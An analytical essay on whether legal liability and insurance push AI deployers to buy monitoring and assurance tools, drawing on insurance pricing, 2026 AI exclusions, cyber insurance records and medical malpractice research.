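Buyers can't easily judge the providers either. Brown told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and that impressive online profiles don't show whether someone has ever done the work. The largest companies turn to one of a few well-known firms. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says "AI audit" may mean a review of how a company governs AI or a test for unequal outcomes, which are very different jobs. All three of these providers would gain from clearer standards and more demand, but they are also admitting weaknesses in their own industry.

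Some researchers are trying to standardise assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. The researchers tried this framework on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts about it. The process found problems specific to each system, but the researchers tested it on only two and call for larger and longer studies.

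Monitoring practice is also unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and didn't know which commercial tools to trust, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the tools.

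Several of the problems they list would affect an airline's refund monitor. To know whether the monitor works, the airline needs a reliable set of correct answers to compare with the chatbot's, and such sets are often missing, late or costly. It also has to decide how far the error rate may rise before someone steps in, and notice when the chatbot's performance slowly worsens, perhaps because passengers have begun asking different questions. A court deciding whether the airline monitored carefully enough would struggle with the same problems and have few standards to consult.

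Participants also cited the price of comprehensive monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who can run it as obstacles. One said that customers have no reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they see its value. Another complained that developers and deployers lack incentives to worry about harm to people. Liability is supposed to provide those incentives, but the participants' remarks suggest that it had not done so by 2025.

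### Why more demand may not bring better tools

If more lawsuits made deployers hurry to buy assurance, good providers would benefit only if buyers could recognise them. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced the £1.01 billion estimate, names unequal information as one of four barriers to the market. The same problem arises with used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and the owners of good cars won't sell.

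Suppose a thorough evaluation of an airline's chatbot costs the provider $40,000 and is worth $60,000 to the airline in errors avoided. A superficial one costs $3,000 to produce and is worth $5,000. The airline can't tell the reports apart. If half the providers are thorough, it will pay at most $32,500, the average value. Thorough providers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only superficial evaluations remain.

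Suppose the airline is also liable for harm, and both kinds of report save it $10,000 in legal costs because courts can't tell them apart either. The airline will then pay up to $42,500, so thorough providers can stay in business. But they earn only $2,500 on each sale, while superficial providers earn $39,500, so new firms will mostly copy the superficial ones. Once thorough providers make up less than about 45% of the market, the airline's top price falls below $40,000 and they leave again. The airline then pays up to $15,000 for a superficial report that would have been worth $5,000 without the threat of lawsuits, so spending on assurance rises without making passengers safer.

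The outcome depends on both reports being worth the same in court. If judges and opposing experts expose the weaknesses of the superficial report, its legal value falls and thorough providers gain an advantage. Accreditation could also help buyers tell the two kinds of report apart.

The same report from Frontier Economics lists positive externalities, meaning benefits that go to people who did not pay. An airline that commissions a good test of a rented chatbot pays the full cost, though the results would help every other company renting it. Sharing the results would spread the cost. Liability may discourage sharing, since Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure among the reasons companies give for keeping information private.

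Assurance providers also need access to the systems they check, which demand from deployers can't secure by itself. Providers told the DRCF that they had trouble getting access to systems their clients had bought from other developers. AI developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain, and DSIT suggests this is partly because they already have access to the models. So if an airline wants an expert check of its chatbot, the best-informed seller may be the company that built it, which the airline could also face in a lawsuit.

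It is mostly unsettled whether an independent evaluator is partly liable when a system it passed later causes harm. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages firms from becoming evaluators, and Brown wants insurance designed for AI auditors. Deployers also can't yet predict how much weight a court will give a private evaluator's report. Fathom says they can't rely on evaluations as part of a legal defence, but that goes too far, since the court in *Loomis* gave weight to earlier studies of COMPAS.

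This uncertainty probably affects careful providers most. A firm that confirms only that the airline has an AI policy takes much less risk, and can charge less, than one that states that a chatbot's error rate is below 2%, which a later lawsuit can prove wrong.

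## Insurance as a buyer and enforcer of AI safeguards

An airline buying its first chatbot evaluation can't easily tell a thorough one from a superficial one. An insurer covering the airline has more reason to learn the difference because it loses money when a safeguard fails. It also sees the losses of many customers. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could improve the assurance market as well as enlarge it, since the firms that sell audits and tests lose little when a system they approved causes harm. If insurers did this well, premise 4 could hold even though most deployers are poor judges of what they buy.

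Deployers buy monitoring and assurance tools to reduce the cost of liability claims, and liability insurance shifts that cost to the insurer. Whether insurance strengthens or weakens demand for the tools depends mostly on how the insurer prices its policies.

### How a policy could sell a monitor

Suppose an airline applies for insurance against claims over its refund chatbot. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask whether a system talks to customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it, and who manages its risks. They think some of the most useful information is about the person managing the risks, including whether that person can explain the system's main safeguards.

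Applicants often fill in questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so the insurer also requires tests. An evaluation on typical refund questions measures how often the chatbot fails. Red-teaming looks for its worst failures, such as revealing another passenger's booking. For multi-agent systems, Trout and colleagues add *chaos testing*, in which testers corrupt one agent's output and check whether the other agents contain the error.

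The insurer uses the test results to set the premium. In Trout and colleagues' formula, it multiplies the likely cost of a claim by the probability of a claim per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and adds a profit margin. Say the chatbot answers 100,000 refund questions a year, the tests find two wrong answers per thousand, and one wrong answer in ten leads to a claim costing $2,000. The insurer expects 20 claims and $40,000 of losses. If its profit margin is a fifth of the premium, it charges $50,000.

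A monitor that prevents 60% of the errors would cut the premium to $20,000, so the airline would come out ahead at any price below $30,000 a year. Without insurance, the same monitor would save only the $24,000 of claims it prevents. Insurance priced this way makes the tool slightly more attractive than liability alone does, and it gives the airline a definite discount instead of a lawyer's estimate of the saving.

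The chatbot will change after the policy starts, so the insurer has to keep checking it. Trout and colleagues propose repeating the tests every quarter or so and auditing in two rounds, with time between them for the customer to fix problems. Customers who don't fix them would pay more or lose their cover at renewal. Trout and colleagues expect cloud companies and model developers to later send insurers data directly, such as which model version a customer runs, whether its content filter is on, and whether the system stops for human approval where it should.

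Finally, when a passenger makes a claim, the insurer checks the logs to see what happened and whether the airline kept the safeguards it had promised. If the insurer records which safeguards were in place each time, it learns which ones work and can change its questions and prices, as malpractice insurers did with pooled claims over anaesthesia. If the policy excludes faults in the underlying model, an adjuster might also need the logs to put the passenger's question to that model without the airline's instructions and see whether it makes the same mistake.

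### When cover makes deployers less careful

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. If the airline's insurer charges a $50,000 premium regardless of the test results, the monitor saves the airline nothing, so the airline has less reason to buy it than if it were uninsured. A deductible restores part of the incentive. If the airline pays the first $500 of each claim, a monitor that prevents 12 claims saves it $6,000, a quarter of what it would save an uninsured airline.

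Insurers can sometimes reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this is most likely when policyholders had too little reason to be careful before they bought insurance, for example because they could never pay for a disaster or because they ignore rare ones. The insurer must also work to reduce risk. In one US study the paper cites, drivers who accepted monitoring in the hope of a discount became 30% safer. In studies of pollution insurance, the results vary with the size of the accident. Cover for catastrophes such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it or reduced it only a little.

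Trout's article is about frontier AI developers, and its reasoning is less encouraging for deployers such as airlines and dental practices. Most chatbot errors are small and frequent, so they resemble the pollution cases in which insurance did little good. Insurers also spend far more effort on large customers, because inspecting a small one costs nearly as much and protects less premium. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of the attention. A dental practice with an AI receptionist will probably get a standard policy form and price.

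An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh of insurance against employees' lawsuits, the kind of policy an employer would use to cover claims over its screening software. The study found that insurers focused on coaching employers to avoid being sued rather than on making workplaces healthier. An insurer with the same focus would recommend the cheap certificate from the earlier cost example over the monitor. Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, and argues that stricter liability helps prevent it by leaving lawyers less to argue about.

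### The exclusions of 2026

Most insurance that pays for AI failures doesn't mention AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* gives the example of a malpractice policy, which can cover a doctor who uses AI. The industry calls this *silent cover*, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. The insurer charges nothing extra for the risk and, according to a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, collects little information about it. Silent cover therefore weakens a deployer's incentive to prevent AI failures, a problem known as moral hazard, without any of the checks that might offset it.

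Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which mainly pays for injuries and property damage. The exclusions took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages.

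Insurers don't always use the exclusions they have approval for. AIG, for instance, secured the option but has said it has no current plans to use it. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals, and in July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents.

The standard exclusion form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", which plainly includes the airline's chatbot. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that under this wording a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

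CSIS illustrates how little cover remains with a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 have cover available. This count overstates the gap, since a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk. Employment insurance still covers discrimination by AI hiring tools, and cyber insurance still covers privacy breaches, which are two of the areas where deployers have the clearest legal exposure.

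### What specialist insurers ask for

A few insurers sell cover that explicitly names AI. The table lists the main products CSIS describes and the tests or controls it reports for each.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Reported tests or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that misses an agreed level of performance | An agreed accuracy or error rate, which the model must meet |
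| AIUC | AI agents, up to $50 million | Certification against AIUC-1, with quarterly outside tests |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | None named |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI, for medium-sized and large deployers | None named |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act, for firms that develop or run their own models | None named |

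Beazley, another insurer, makes its customers answer structured questions about how they govern AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

Munich Re links cover to measurement most directly. Its policy pays when an AI model performs worse than agreed, so somebody has to measure performance while the model is in use. A hospital that insured a diagnostic model this way would need a reliable record of the model's errors even if no patient ever sued. Munich Re also insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

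AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, goes furthest in prescribing safeguards. It publishes its own standard, AIUC-1, which it revises every quarter. To get certified, a company must reach set scores in tests that outsiders repeat each quarter. The standard requires measures against invented answers, such as filters that check whether a source supports each answer, and citations that users can see. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards against invented answers but doesn't require them, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention the problem.

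Air Canada's chatbot misstated the bereavement fare policy while linking to the correct version, so citations alone would not have protected the airline. A filter or a quarterly test on bereavement fares would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

Cristian Trout, who wrote the article on regulation by insurance and led the joint report that compares these standards, works for AIUC, as do some of his co-authors on the report. They disclose this and note that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the alternatives and changes often. AIUC profits when companies need its certificate, but unlike an ordinary auditor, it also has an insurance business that suffers if certified systems keep causing claims.

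The firm that sells a policy doesn't always carry the risk, however. Armilla is a *managing general agent*, a firm that sells and administers policies for other insurers, in this case Chaucer and Axis Capital at Lloyd's. Those insurers carry the risk, so they have the strongest reason to insist on good tests.

Deployers may also find these products hard to buy. AXA XL's cover excludes companies that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT, so an airline with a rented chatbot would not qualify. AIUC's best-known customer is ElevenLabs, which develops AI voices and can show its AIUC certificate to its own clients. Trout and colleagues say demand is concentrated among technology companies, firms with outside investors, and firms in finance, law and medicine.

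### Whether exclusions raise or cut demand for tools

When an insurer excludes AI losses, the deployer bears them again, so the moral hazard disappears along with the cover. In the airline example, a company with silent cover at a flat price gains nothing from the monitor, but once the insurer excludes AI, the monitor saves the company $24,000 a year.

The excluded company might also buy specialist cover that requires testing. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts such "repurchase demand". In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey doesn't show whether they would also accept quarterly testing.

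CSIS stresses the opposite effect. Many businesses refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have insurance, so CSIS argues that an activity no one will insure is effectively prohibited for many companies. An airline that drops its chatbot for this reason no longer needs to monitor it, but its passengers also stop getting wrong answers from it. Demand for monitoring tools could therefore fall without making anyone less safe, unless the staff who replace the chatbot make more mistakes than it did.

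AI exclusions in insurance policies probably raise demand for monitoring and assurance tools among large companies, which can absorb the loss and are unlikely to give up AI. Small companies may stop using AI or carry on uninsured. A firm that couldn't pay a large judgment has little reason to buy these tools after an exclusion, and its victims lose the insurer that would have paid them.

A blanket exclusion does not reward safeguards, because the company remains uninsured however well it monitors its chatbot. Under Berkley's wording, a monitor built on a second AI model would itself count as a use of AI. An insurer that wanted to encourage good tools would exclude unmonitored systems and cover monitored ones.

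### The argument from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against hacking and data breaches. It hoped that insurers would find out which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff argue that insurers didn't do this and that AI insurers probably won't either.

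Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers can't tell good security from bad. Large companies' computer systems are too complicated to inspect cheaply, so insurers send long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security pays the same as before. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess.

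Competition makes the problem worse. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) describes how brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and how insurers that demand more may lose business. Insurers may also fail to learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they provide after a breach sometimes prevent investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. Lawyers would have the same concern about a log of ignored chatbot alerts.

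Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that the cyber market has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some required defences, including multi-factor authentication. He also thinks insurers can test AI systems far more cheaply than they could test a nuclear power plant, so they can base prices on performance tests instead of waiting years for claims data.

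He adds that even crude pricing can help, because a premium that rises with the scale of a company's AI use gives the company a reason to use AI less where the risk isn't worth it. This wouldn't help sell monitors, though, because an airline charged by the number of AI conversations wouldn't lower its premium by making them more accurate.

The two sides partly agree. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to price some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and that narrow guarantees of a model's performance already exist. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes find it more worthwhile to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Both sides want governments to require companies to report incidents.

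Much of their disagreement is about whether an insurer will pay for thorough tests while its rivals require only a form. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters lose the power to insist on safeguards when insurers compete hard for customers. They want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to impose minimum requirements on everyone. If reinsurers don't, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction seems more likely for ordinary business policies, while specialists such as AIUC may keep testing a smaller group of customers who want the certificate.

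An insurer also needs evidence that performance tests predict claims before it uses them in the pricing formula. The tests measure how often the airline's chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how often those answers will lead to claims, and the insurer still has few AI claims to compare with the scores. Insured companies may also learn to prepare their systems for the test. Trout and colleagues recommend rewarding companies that give testers deeper access, which would make such preparation harder.

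### Whether cyber insurers' requirements cut losses

Multi-factor authentication is the usual example of a safeguard that insurers spread. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making it standard practice. But companies may also have had other reasons to adopt it, and its spread alone doesn't show how much harm it prevented.

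The best recent figures come from Trout and colleagues, who report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. This qualifies Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that premiums ignore safeguards. A 25% discount would save the airline $12,500 on its $50,000 premium, less than half of the $30,000 it would save under fully risk-based pricing. Nuclear insurers, who inspect plants closely, have varied premiums by up to about 40%.

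The report also compares *loss ratios*, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, for the 20 largest groups selling cyber insurance in the United States. The best-performing quartile consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that insurers who choose customers carefully and require good security have fewer and smaller claims.

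These figures are weak evidence that insurers made anyone safer. The report picks out the best quarter by loss ratio, which is bound to look better than the market, and some of its members may just have been lucky. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more or by turning away careless companies without making them more careful. A German survey addresses the question more directly, finding that insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The difference is large, but careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance and to be accepted for it. Following the same companies before and after they bought cover would be a better test.

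Even if cyber insurers' requirements had been effective, they would have addressed only part of the problem. Trout and colleagues estimate that insurance covers 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Premise 4 therefore looks most plausible for a large deployer that buys specialist cover and has its system tested. For a small business that fills in a form once a year, the record of cyber insurance gives little reason to think the insurer would notice whether the business had bought the monitor or the certificate.

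### Four proposals from CSIS

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover it and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They put the cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion in the United States alone, whereas Trout and colleagues put it at about $16 billion worldwide. Either figure shows that an insurance market can grow large, but not whether the insured companies became more secure. CSIS, which accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism of cyber insurers, makes four proposals for avoiding the same problems with AI insurance.

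The first is a national database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and would get some legal protection in return. They would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and CSIS suggests that Congress shield those reports from discovery in lawsuits. These protections would remove one reason for companies to keep failures quiet. To help insurers price safeguards, though, companies would also have to report which safeguards were in place.

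Under the second proposal, state and federal officials would form a working group on insurance exclusions before exclusion wording for AI agents becomes standard. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify what companies can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. A deployer that wrongly believes its policy covers AI has no reason to look for better tools or specialist cover until it learns otherwise.

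Third, the federal government would back private insurers in a catastrophe, such as a fault in a widely used model that harms thousands of companies' customers at once. CSIS prefers the American system for nuclear accidents, in which operators and then the whole industry pay before the government does. A guarantee that paid too early would create moral hazard of its own. This proposal matters less for ordinary deployers, though insurers might offer them more cover if someone else took the worst losses.

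The last proposal is the most relevant to premise 4. Governments would license independent organizations to check AI systems against measurable standards, and NIST would help the bodies writing those standards agree on definitions and tests. An insurer could then rely on a licensed verifier's findings instead of sending its own experts to every customer, which would make testing affordable for smaller policies. The idea comes from Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research and has an interest in the idea's success. It would work only if the verifiers' tests predict which systems cause harm, and if governments revoke the licences of verifiers whose approved systems keep failing.

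## What malpractice liability bought in medicine

The fifth premise is that the tools deployers buy for legal reasons reduce harm. Ordinary AI deployers have lost too few cases to test it. American doctors have worked under the threat of lawsuits for decades, and economists have measured how they behave when the threat weakens. About 31% of US physicians have ever faced a malpractice suit, according to data from 2016 to 2022 in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026). More than 70% of those suits end without a payment. Insurance usually covers the payments in the others, but the doctor still bears the stress, the lost time and the damage to her reputation, so she has reason to avoid even a lawsuit she expects to win.

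### Extra care and withheld care

Doctors practicing defensive medicine may order a scan they consider unnecessary, or they may avoid a risky operation or decline to treat a patient who is likely to do badly. The practice was first formally described in the United States in the early 1970s, according to *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*.

AI deployers can respond in both ways too. An airline worried about lawsuits could pay for a second monitor that it doesn't expect to catch anything, or it could instruct its chatbot never to discuss refunds. The instruction costs almost nothing and prevents wrong answers about refunds, but passengers also lose the correct ones.

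Decisions that doctors make to protect themselves from lawsuits can still help patients. A scan ordered only for that reason sometimes finds a tumour, and some patients are better off without an operation that a surgeon refuses for fear of being sued. To find out whether such decisions help patients overall, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes when doctors face more or less legal risk.

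### When patients cannot sue

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. During the 1980s many states passed *tort reforms*, which make lawsuits harder to win or less rewarding, for example by capping damages. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability cut medical spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so the extra care that doctors gave under stronger liability apparently saved few lives.

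A cap on damages only weakens the threat of a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies a setting that removes it for some patients. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families and retired service members can, and every patient in the military's health system can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

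| Patient | Treatment at a base hospital | Treatment at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Base hospitals may treat everyone less intensively than civilian hospitals do, so Frakes and Gruber used the other patients to measure the ordinary difference between the two. Suppose soldiers' care costs 12% less on base than off, and families' care costs 7% less. Families can sue in both places, so immunity can't explain their 7%, but it would account for the remaining 5 points of the soldiers' difference. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

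The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. By either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, and their doctors ordered 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber compared deaths and hospital readmissions and found no evidence that these patients did worse, but they did not consider this conclusive. One of them told an interviewer, in *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, that doctors do practise defensive medicine but its effect on US health spending is limited.

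NBER notes that the setting is unusual because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, which may change their reasons for ordering tests, and because serving soldiers are healthier than most patients. A small loss of quality would also be hard to detect among young, fit people, few of whom die in hospital.

In 2020 the same two economists studied childbirth in the military system and found the opposite effect. Immunity raised the rate of caesareans by about 4%, so doctors who faced possible lawsuits operated slightly less often. This looks like withheld care, because a caesarean is major surgery and its complications can also lead to a lawsuit. The result is hard to reconcile with a common saying among obstetricians, quoted by De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025) in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, that patients only sue over the caesareans doctors don't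 perform. Courtemanche and Garuccio also treat childbirth as an exception in their review of tort reforms, where they conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the services patients receive, but not in obstetrics or diagnostic testing.

### Why doctors report more than economists find

Surveys suggest a much larger problem. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite several, including a 2005 survey of Pennsylvania specialists in which 93% said they practised defensive medicine. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*, a recent survey in Egypt, also found high rates, with no significant difference between surgeons and other doctors.

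Part of the gap arises because the survey counted doctors and the military study measured care. If 93 doctors in 100 each ordered one unnecessary $200 scan a month, and each doctor's patients received $50,000 of care a month, the survey figure would be 93%, but the scans would add less than 0.4% to spending. Extra and withheld care can also offset each other. A surgeon who orders more scans and refuses expensive operations would report both habits, but his patients' total bills might not change.

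Doctors may also blame lawsuits for tests they would have ordered anyway. A doctor who fears missing a brain bleed is worried about both the patient and a lawsuit, and she may not know which worry made her order the scan. One obstetrician told De Vries et al. that it was unfair to describe colleagues as merely protecting themselves, because their main goal was to keep the baby from harm.

Economists may also be undercounting defensive tests. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, a 2020 editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes doctors' understanding of the law as incomplete and largely unaffected by their actual legal risk. If doctors in a state with a new damages cap fear lawsuits as much as before, they will order just as many tests, and a comparison of the two periods will count none of those tests as defensive. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of qualitative research,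 similarly warns that tort reform may do little if the culture and regulation around doctors stay the same. The military study is less open to this objection because immunity there is complete, but it still depends on doctors knowing which patients can sue.

The effect on spending is probably a little above the 5% that Frakes and Gruber found, and far below what a reader might infer from a figure like 93%.

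### Whether the threat of lawsuits improves care

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between doctors' liability risk and the quality or results of care. Liability risk had no apparent link with avoidable hospitalizations or readmissions. Twelve studies used other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction. Seven found no association, and five found one in some analyses.

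The *JAMA* editorial objected that Mello and colleagues had pooled subtle changes in the law with direct measures of liability such as claims and premiums, which may have biased the review towards finding no effect. A law that barely changes the threat of a lawsuit can't show much about how that threat affects patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio's newer count of findings on whether tort reforms reduced malpractice risk, meaning claims, premiums or doctors' own perception of the risk, gives the objection some support. Among the studies with stronger designs, damage caps and general reform packages reduced the risk in ten findings and made no difference in three. Other reforms reduced it in three, made no difference in five and increased it in two.

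Caps do change the threat. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude from more than 100 findings that caps lower total spending without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their work, and hospitals stand to gain from caps, but the conclusion matches Kessler and McClellan's from thirty years earlier. The evidence on diagnostic tests is less consistent. One study found that caps reduced X-ray orders, while another found that caps increased spending on imaging for Medicare patients.

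Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, examined the legal standard of care separately from the size of awards and found a more encouraging result. They used hospital discharge records to study states that had changed how they define negligence. Care seems to have improved where the law began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. It did not measurably decline where the law began to accept lower standards or where states capped damages.

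If AI deployers respond the same way, what courts require will matter more than how much they award. A ruling that airlines must read their monitors' alerts could prevent more errors than one that doubled damages without specifying what the airline should have done.

### Anaesthetists and the oximeter

The best case for premise 5 comes from anaesthesia. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries (Cheney 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). Their insurance premiums rose sharply. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started several safety programmes. One of them, the Closed Claims Project, was meant to find out what was injuring patients.

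Severe injuries from anaesthesia are so rare that even a group of hospitals sees too few to study. Malpractice insurers had detailed files on these injuries, including hospital records, expert opinions and settlement costs. Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and summarised closed claims on a standard form for a database. The database doesn't identify the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, and nobody can match an entry to its original file. By 1999 it held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organizations. AI deployers who worry that a record of their failures will help plaintiffs could share claims in the same way.

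The claims showed that breathing problems caused a large share of the deaths and brain damage. Some patients got too little air, and in others the doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two devices can reveal these mistakes within minutes. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, and it detects almost none if the tube is in the gullet.

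For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 closed claims from 17 insurers and judged that additional monitors could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries. The preventable injuries had a median severity of 9 on a scale where 9 means death, compared with 5 for the others, and cost 11 times as much to settle. If that ratio held for average payments, monitors could have prevented claims that accounted for more than four-fifths of the money paid out. The reviewers thought that an oximeter and a capnograph together might have prevented 93% of the preventable injuries. They knew how each case had ended, though, so hindsight probably made some injuries look easier to prevent than they were.

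Harvard's teaching hospitals published minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia in 1986, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the same year. The society later required oximetry during surgery and carbon dioxide measurement to confirm the position of the breathing tube. Cheney notes that the claims data were the only substantial nationwide evidence, though he doesn't claim that the society would have done nothing without them.

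Insurers then offered doctors discounts for complying. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes a Massachusetts agreement that took 15% or 20% off premiums, depending on the type of policy, for anaesthetists who followed the society's standards and used both devices where appropriate. A Texas insurer raised its discount from 6% in 1987 to 25%. In Alabama, doctors had to document that they used the devices, and an insurer in Louisiana made oximeters compulsory. Even without the discount, the standard premium for participating anaesthetists in Massachusetts fell from $24,268 to $17,219 by July 1990.

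These discounts were about as large as the best that cyber insurers now offer, but the condition for getting them was much easier to check. An insurer can find out whether an anaesthetist uses an oximeter, and one oximeter works much like another, but neither is true of chatbot monitors.

The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received six in the second half of 1987, after the agreement began, but none involved a participating anaesthetist. It received no such claims between January 1988 and March 1989, and only two in the following eleven months. One of those involved faulty equipment, and in the other the patient had a capnograph but no oximeter.

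These numbers are small, and the most careful doctors may have joined first. The discounts also may not have been essential. An insurer in Colorado published safety guidelines without requiring or paying for compliance, and claims against anaesthetists still declined.

National figures show a similar trend over a longer period. Posner (2001), in *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*, reports that death and brain damage fell from 56% of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, while breathing-related events fell from 36% to 14%. These are shares of claims, so they would also fall if patients began to sue more often over minor injuries. The database doesn't record how many operations went well, so it can't be used to rule this out.

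Cheney gives two reasons to think that severe injuries actually became rarer. Premiums fell, which would be unlikely if such injuries were as common as before. Claims over difficulty inserting the breathing tube, which better monitoring would not prevent, also stayed roughly constant while claims over problems that monitors detect declined.

### What the oximeter trials found

Randomised trials give less support. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients. In two of the trials, every patient wore an oximeter, but staff could normally see the readings for only one group. That group had fewer episodes of low oxygen, so staff evidently acted on what they saw. But the review found no evidence that oximeters improved patients' final outcomes.

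The largest oximeter trial, published in 1993, randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with or without an oximeter. Staff diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often in the oximeter group and gave those patients more oxygen. They detected signs that the heart was short of blood in 12 of the oximeter patients and 26 of the others. Yet 10% of the oximeter patients had complications after surgery, against 9.4% of the others, and the same number in each group died in hospital. Eighty per cent of the anaesthetists felt more secure with an oximeter, which is a reason to buy one whether or not it helps patients.

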